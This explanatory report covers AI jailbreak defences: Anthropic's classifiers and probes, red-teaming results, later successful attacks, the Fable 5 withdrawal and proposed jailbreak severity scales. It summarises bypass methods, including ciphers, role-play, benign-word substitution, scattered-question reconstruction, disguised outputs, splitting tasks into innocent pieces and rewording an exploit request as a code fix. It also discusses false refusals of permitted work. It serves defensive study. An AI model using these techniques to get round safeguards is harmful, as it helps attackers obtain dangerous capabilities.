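Here $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw score after token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. Training on this maximum alone is unstable because only the highest-scoring token in each example provides a training signal. Sharma and colleagues therefore start by training on every token's estimate and gradually shift to the maximum.

### How the first version fared

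For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report security flaws). About 183 of them actively took part over two months. Each tried to get a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model guarded by the classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that interval.

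A grading model compared each answer with a checklist of details taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five. A software error made one report look at first like a complete success, because it let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

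Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would already show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this with a simple model of a multi-step process. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, and it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In the test itself, over thirty reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Willison's objection still applies to an attacker who already knows most of a process and lacks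 one or two steps.

The high scores may also overstate what the attackers got. In many of the best reports, attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long replies that happened to match many items on the checklist. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

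The prototype was impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a lighter system on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules for chemical weapons only, and tested it with automated attacks instead of human red teamers. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. These figures describe the lighter system, while the 3,000 hours of red teaming often quoted beside them tested the prototype.

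The 0.38-point figure also depends on how little the rules covered. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Even the chemical rules caused more noticeable false refusals on chemistry questions. Critics can fairly object that filters this narrow do nothing about fraud or harassment, which they leave to safety training. Widening the filters causes more refusals, and the increase is likely to be largest in dual-use fields, as Anthropic found when it later gave its cyber filters a larger safety margin.

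In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to jailbreak it. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Over about 3,700 hours, 339 people took part. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer and adapt the prompt for some other questions. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

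The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although an operator would normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. Real attackers, however, can take more than a week.

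### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing found two kinds of attack that evaded both the input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through something innocent, such as a computer program, and Claude puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier without access to the user's message cannot identify what the "flavorings" stand for.

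Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads Claude's reply as it is generated, together with the user's messages. Disguising a harmful reply is then much less useful, because the classifier also reads the messages in which the user set up the disguise. A harmful question scattered in pieces also tends to become recognizable once Claude begins to reassemble it. The existing input classifier worked well on the whole exchange without special training.

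Red-teamers then attacked both designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by just over half. But these counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. The reasoning about disguises supports the exchange classifier at least as much as this count does.

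It was also expensive. Reading replies with a model as large as Haiku made it cost 50% more than the old pair.

### Cascades

To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier reads everything, and the expensive one reads only what the cheap one finds suspicious. If they cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the cheap classifier escalates a share $r$ of exchanges, the average cost is

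$$c_1 + r\,c_2.$$

Suppose the first-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second-stage classifier uses 20, and 5% of exchanges go on to the second stage. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per exchange, a tenth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything.

The first classifier, which uses less compute than the second, can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses a little computing and does not refuse anybody. Missed attacks are more serious because they never reach the second classifier. If the first classifier catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the two together catch only about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the great majority of attacks from their earlier red teaming.

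Anthropic's first cascade escalated about 10% of traffic and used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from rebuilding the more compute-intensive classifier on a newer model with more efficient software, which alone reduced compute threefold.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who quote OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a fast classifier first determines whether an exchange is about biology, and a more computationally intensive check then examines those that are. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm or jailbreaking instead of a topic. Classifying by topic is easier, but it sends all biology exchanges to the second stage, including harmless ones such as students' homework questions.

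### Reading the model's activations

The cheap classifier in Anthropic's first cascade was still a language model, and running it on every exchange made up about 77% of the cascade's cost. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a simple classifier like the one Ye and colleagues used to study roles. As Claude processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

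$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

In this formula, $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the layers at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

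Two adjustments made the probe accurate enough to use. The first was to average the raw scores, $w^\top \psi_t + b$, over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger the probe. In deployment, the software keeps a running average instead, which takes less memory.

The other deals with a problem in the training labels, which say whether an exchange as a whole is harmful but not where the harm begins. Two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph and then part ways. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, since half the examples that contain it carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead give the error at each position $t$ a weight

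$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged raw score. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can call the opening of a harmful reply harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it recognises the harm when it comes. A confident alarm in a harmless reply is costly, as it should be, because in use one alarm ends the reply.

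On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, attacks got past the best probe about 1.4% of the time, which almost matched a full classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. It also made different mistakes from the classifier, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. The final decision uses both raw scores:

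$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the system, claims that Claude's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. Google DeepMind's experience suggests some caution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were useful and took little compute, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and training on long inputs took more than ten times as much compute. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved problems. Cunningham and colleagues truncated their recorded exchanges to 20,000 tokens when comparing probes, so their 1.4% figure does not show how a probe performs on very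 long prompts.

### Cost, refusals and "no universal jailbreak"

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues built. Costs are relative to the old pair of classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
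| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 40-fold cost reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Relative to the old pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. The effect on total running cost matters more to a customer. According to Anthropic, the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 classifiers added 23.7%.

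The refusal rate of 0.05% was measured in a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the filters classified real traffic without blocking it. Anthropic presents this as an 87% fall from the 0.38% in the first paper. The like-for-like comparison in the table shows a fall of only about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The rate is still low, at one query in 2,000, but if one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier illustration, at least four-fifths of the refusals would affect harmless users.

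Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They could earn up to $35,000, and Anthropic gave them practice questions with the grading checklists. "No universal jailbreak" meant that no single attack got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to more than five. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain, and this attack meets that definition.

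Anthropic's documents also define "universal" in other ways. Sharma and colleagues wrote of "the vast majority" of queries, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company's standing offer to outside testers, describes a technique that works reliably whatever the request. The strictest definition makes the defense look strongest, because fewer attacks meet it. But an attacker who got detailed answers to six of eight questions might still be stuck, depending on which two were missing.

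The table's zero for the first cascade also needs qualifying, because expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, according to a footnote in the paper, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds nothing may therefore show only that the best attackers did not take part. The final system also received the fewest queries, at 198,000. At the old pair's rate, that many queries would have turned up between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding one is encouraging but could be luck.

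All these results come from Anthropic, which sells the product. It chose the questions, wrote the rules of the bounty and used its own models to grade the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* passed peer review at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but reviewers do not rerun a red-teaming campaign. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six widely used graders on answers that people had labelled, and warns that the apparent strength of an attack can depend substantially on which grader a study uses. For its public challenge, Anthropic estimated that rerunning an improved version of its grader would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. That is reassuring about technical faults, but it does not settle whether half of an unguarded model's detail is the right threshold.

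### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Some attackers avoid asking the harmful question by splitting the task into smaller, innocent questions, asking them separately and combining the answers themselves. An exchange classifier can spot a harmful question that was split into pieces when Claude reassembles it in the conversation, but Anthropic cannot see attackers combining answers elsewhere. Some of Sharma and colleagues' red-teamers tried this method.

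*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measured how well splitting works. The combined answers became more accurate as the researchers used more sub-questions, but a direct answer to the original question was better when the model was willing to give one. So a filter that forces attackers to split their questions still leaves them with worse answers.

Defenders can also argue that splitting a harmful task requires expertise. Someone has to know which sub-questions to ask and how the answers fit together, and Sharma and colleagues' untrained weapon-maker lacks that knowledge. The argument is weaker if another model can do the planning. In the same benchmark, the researchers improved an open-weight Qwen model's ability to split harmful tasks by training it only on harmless exam questions. Claude's filters would not affect such a model, though it would also need enough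 knowledge of the subject to plan the work.

Agents make the problem harder because they can carry out the steps of a harmful task as well as describe them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful tasks for agents, each divided into three to nine steps, six on average. No step contains both the capability and the details that together make the task harmful. To check that the steps looked innocent, the researchers gave three guard models each step on its own, which is also how a filter would receive it if it checked every request separately.

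The method has reportedly worked on a recent commercial model, but the evidence is limited. *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, relays a claim by a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator that he bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards with several methods, including splitting requests and recombining the answers outside the model. When the article appeared, Anthropic had not commented in detail, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

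A stricter threshold is a poor remedy because the pieces are harmless for nearly everyone who asks about them. The defender would have to examine many requests together to detect when one account, or several related ones, is collecting the parts of something dangerous.

### What outside testers have found since

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system. AISI has published the most damaging result. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for questions about biological misuse, against both the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5's input classifier.

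Davies and colleagues tested the classifiers that were in service on 27 November 2025, a few days before the shadow deployment of the final system began. Their result therefore does not directly contradict Cunningham and colleagues' claim about that system. The attack took months to develop, and AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The search used hundreds of thousands of queries and set off many alarms. Davies and colleagues worked from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and they think that an ordinary account would probably have lost access. Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before publication, and both have developed countermeasures.

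Anthropic's own researchers later confirmed that the weakness remained. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack and scored the results with the latest deployed classifier. The attack evaded it on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on which of three Claude models was answering. The other jailbreaks they tried rarely got through, except for one prompt-injection technique and some complex ciphers.

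Zhu and colleagues also weaken the reassuring argument that elaborate jailbreaks distract a model and so give attackers worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues had measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where two of the attacks on the old classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. On average, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. AISI's attack reduced Opus's performance by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release.

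The attacker's remaining obstacle is the search for a jailbreak, which is slow and conspicuous. AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect that the same person has just made 100,000 failed attempts. Such monitoring works against whoever develops the jailbreak, but someone who obtains a finished one can use it without searching. One aim of Anthropic's standing bounty is to give people a single channel for reporting jailbreaks already in public circulation.

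## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

Anthropic also uses classifiers to keep people from using its models for cyberattacks. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, and the US government restricted the model three days after its release. Anthropic then withdrew it worldwide for more than two weeks. Developers and officials had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should intervene. Anthropic and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, have since proposed scales for rating jailbreaks.

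### Release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent the public from using that ability.

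On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by the blogger thezvi, the directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

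The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An unnamed person told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology executives who raised concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials that week. Amazon would not confirm this, according to insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek report that relays the Reuters story. A spokesperson said only that governments sometimes ask for the company's view of security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

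On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. In a letter that day, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to the newsletter account *fables return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### The cyber classifiers and their safety margin

Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity requests, many of which are dual-use. The classifiers are similar to Anthropic's filters for weapons questions. After the model returned, Anthropic published a post that divided cybersecurity work into four categories.

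| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
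| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

The classifiers are designed to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including a large fraction of low-risk requests. These blocked low-risk requests make up most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might choose to do this. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability $p$ of being harmful. Let $L$ be the cost of answering a harmful request and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when $pL > (1-p)c$, which means when

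$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the classifier should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Most of the requests it blocks near that threshold will be innocent. A more dangerous model behind the classifier makes $L$ larger, which justifies blocking more innocent requests.

A wide margin also makes jailbreaking harder. A disguise that lowers the classifier's estimate from 60% to 5% would get past a filter that blocks at 10%, but not one that blocks at 1%. Anthropic therefore distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was minor.

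When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This makes a false refusal less disruptive, since the user usually still gets an answer. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes this happening when its author used Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks.

The classifiers are one of several layers of defense. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks after they happen. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which the company published on the day of the withdrawal, admits that this retention rule hurts the company with its customers.

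To return the model to service, Anthropic trained another classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It says that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would withstand an adaptive attack. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, verified the figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

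### The argument over the Amazon report

Anthropic's main argument is that the bypass gave attackers no new capability. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but outsiders can use these models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the results.

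Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, believes she is the only outside expert to have read that report. According to her account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted others, and told the models to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers changed the request to "fix this code", they got output that they could turn, in several manual steps, into scripts for testing the patches. Such a script may have to trigger a flaw to show that the patch stops it, so it can also show how to exploit the flaw.

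Moussouris concluded that this should never have triggered an export control. Willison agreed with her that the episode was absurd, because programmers use coding models to fix bugs, and security holes are the most important bugs to fix. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called the directive "cartoonish" and could not tell whether it targeted Anthropic specifically or came from extreme caution about national security. Thezvi denied that there had been any jailbreak.

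That last claim is too strong. Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws when the researchers asked directly, then dealt with the same flaws when they reworded the request, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense of the word. However, Anthropic lists fixing simple or known flaws as benign work that the classifiers should allow, and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. If those categories apply here, the rewording got the model to do work that Anthropic had blocked only as a safety margin.

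The exploit demonstration fits this account less well. The same list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems like something Fable 5's classifiers should have stopped, even if Haiku could have written it too. But Moussouris's description of manual work and test scripts suggests that the model did not produce an exploit ready for use in an attack. Outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate without the report.

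The government said much less in public about its reasons. Anthropic says that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The fullest public argument in insider.gr's account is a social-media post by David Sacks, a White House adviser who had earlier led its AI policy. He wrote that officials acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration hoped Anthropic would deal with the problem so that Fable 5 could return. Anthropic's statement instead calls the directive a misunderstanding, but it does not address what Amodei told officials beforehand, so the claim that he refused rests on Sacks's word.

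The government had a stronger case than its officials made publicly. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers the flaws that Amazon used, which were known or planted. It cannot show what would have happened if someone had asked Fable 5 to fix a large program containing a subtle flaw that nobody had found. Anthropic says it does not want attackers to have a jailbreak that lets Fable 5 reliably find flaws that no other model can find. A harmless-sounding request to repair code might have been such a jailbreak, and three days after the release an official had reason to want that tested before leaving the model online.

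Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and Anthropic reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. If CAISI judged the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic says, the Commerce Department's own testers rated them more highly than the directive implied. But universal jailbreaks are hard to find, and AI Frontiers argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in a high-risk field.

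Anthropic and Thezvi both accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. Anthropic wants officials to have that power under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Thezvi thinks the White House deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. Both object to stopping a release over a single narrow bypass, because every developer's safeguards have such bypasses. Anthropic argues that applying this standard to all companies would halt nearly every new model.

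In support of this, Resilient Cyber cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how hard a bypass is to find or how much it gives an attacker. Knowing those two things would have helped officials decide what to do about Fable 5.

### Two scales for severity

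Security engineers rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In July, Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale for cyber jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

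Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The maximum score of 4 is for output that matches the level of a human expert or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the parts that work. Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

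Ease of weaponisation is how easily an attacker who knows the technique can use it to carry out an attack. It concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in breaking into computers. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work or stays secret with a trusted reporter gets 0.

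A capability gain of 0 ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for example, if the output includes a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair is possible, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times as serious as the one below. This offers a reason for adding the points. If the risk $R$ is roughly the product of four factors, one for each axis, then

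$$\log R = \log g + \log b + \log w + \log d,$$

where $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ stand for gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Points that measure the logarithms can simply be summed. The argument works only if one point on any axis multiplies the risk by about the same amount, and testing that would take evidence from real attacks.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields only an SQL injection found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

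The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Kumari reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, says the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. The site also finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

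The Forum's four axes are nearly the same, but each runs from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

To see how the scales work, suppose a researcher spends three months and a large computing budget on a jailbreak that makes a model find and exploit one unknown flaw in a popular web server. No other tool can find the flaw. The technique works on nothing else, but a beginner can paste in the prompt and get a working attack.

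| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4: expert-level output with severe consequences | 3: as capable as the model without its safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | 0: a single vulnerability | 0: one target, with no way to adapt the technique |
| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Top score: one prompt, no skill needed | 3: a beginner can run an automated attack |
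| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0: months of specialist work | 0: very heavy spending on computing |

This scores 6 out of 12 on the Forum's scale, although the high capability gain may raise the final rating. On Anthropic's scale, the two high scores and two zeros give a starting level. Assessors could raise that level because an unknown flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

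If someone then posts the prompt online, the last score rises to its maximum on both scales, and the Forum's total becomes 9. If the flaw is public some months later and every security scanner detects it, capability gain drops to 0 and Anthropic's rating drops to CJS-0, even though neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

### Objections to the scales

Anthropic intends the last of those changes. It illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score nothing today. This moving baseline keeps defenders from spending effort on information that attackers can get elsewhere.

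The baseline has a worse consequence when the alternative source is another AI model. If one company's model helps with an attack because its safeguards are poor, a jailbreak that unlocks the same help from a competitor's model scores 0, because it gains the attacker nothing. The scales measure how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, so if competing models improve at the same pace, scores can stay low while the models give more help and the total danger grows. The Forum partly allows for this by stressing that a jailbreak that scores 0 may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies.

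Resilient Cyber's chief worry is that companies that maintain the scale used to judge their own models will face the same doubts as software vendors that rate their own flaws. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass in the Amazon report had a capability gain of 0, and the company's draft scale would have rated the jailbreak that took its product off the market as only informational. That rating may well be correct, but it depends on a comparison that Anthropic designed and ran. Because a score of 0 ends the process, an assessor who accepts the comparison never reaches the other axes.

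The rule against lowering a rating limits a developer's discretion to play down a problem, but it does not help if the first score was too low. An independent assessor with access to the original prompts would be a better safeguard. Outside researchers also need ways to report what they find, and Anthropic has opened a channel through HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Resilient Cyber favors moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System has reached version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Its founding members also include people from developers such as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but they sit alongside representatives of NIST, the NSA and universities.

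A rating of the technique alone also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak matters far more on an agent that can change a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. CVSS, which rates flaws in ordinary software, has caused a similar problem. It describes how bad a flaw could be, not whether attackers are exploiting it or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, yet US federal agencies used it for years to set repair deadlines. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, has now replaced those rules with a decision process that considers such circumstances. Resilient Cyber also cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

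Neither jailbreak scale has an axis for whether attackers are already using the technique. Anthropic does consider this in its response plans, where its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak already being used against power grids or banks. In such a case, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

### The government as judge of safeguards

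Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the controls on Fable 5 were lifted after CAISI reviewed its safeguards. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick described the weeks of work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve" the model. "Approve" is an unusual word here, because the directive was an export control and not part of a licensing system for AI models. In effect, Anthropic needed the department's permission to sell its product, but there was no published test that the product had to pass. It was also unclear whether competitors would face the same treatment. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a US official said similar restrictions on other companies were unlikely.

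As part of the settlement, Anthropic committed to giving designated government partners early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. It will also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The government would then learn of the next serious bypass from the developer, with time to examine it, instead of from a competitor's report after the release.

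Anthropic also committed to working with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for testing the most advanced models. Its June post set no date for the standard and named no tests. The Forum's framework, which followed in November, rates jailbreaks that someone has already found, so developers cannot use it to decide how much testing to do before a release or which results should delay one. In a case like the one in June, it might give officials a common vocabulary for asking whether a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities. They would still have to decide how high a rating justifies withdrawing a model and who should check the rating.

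## FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards on four leading models

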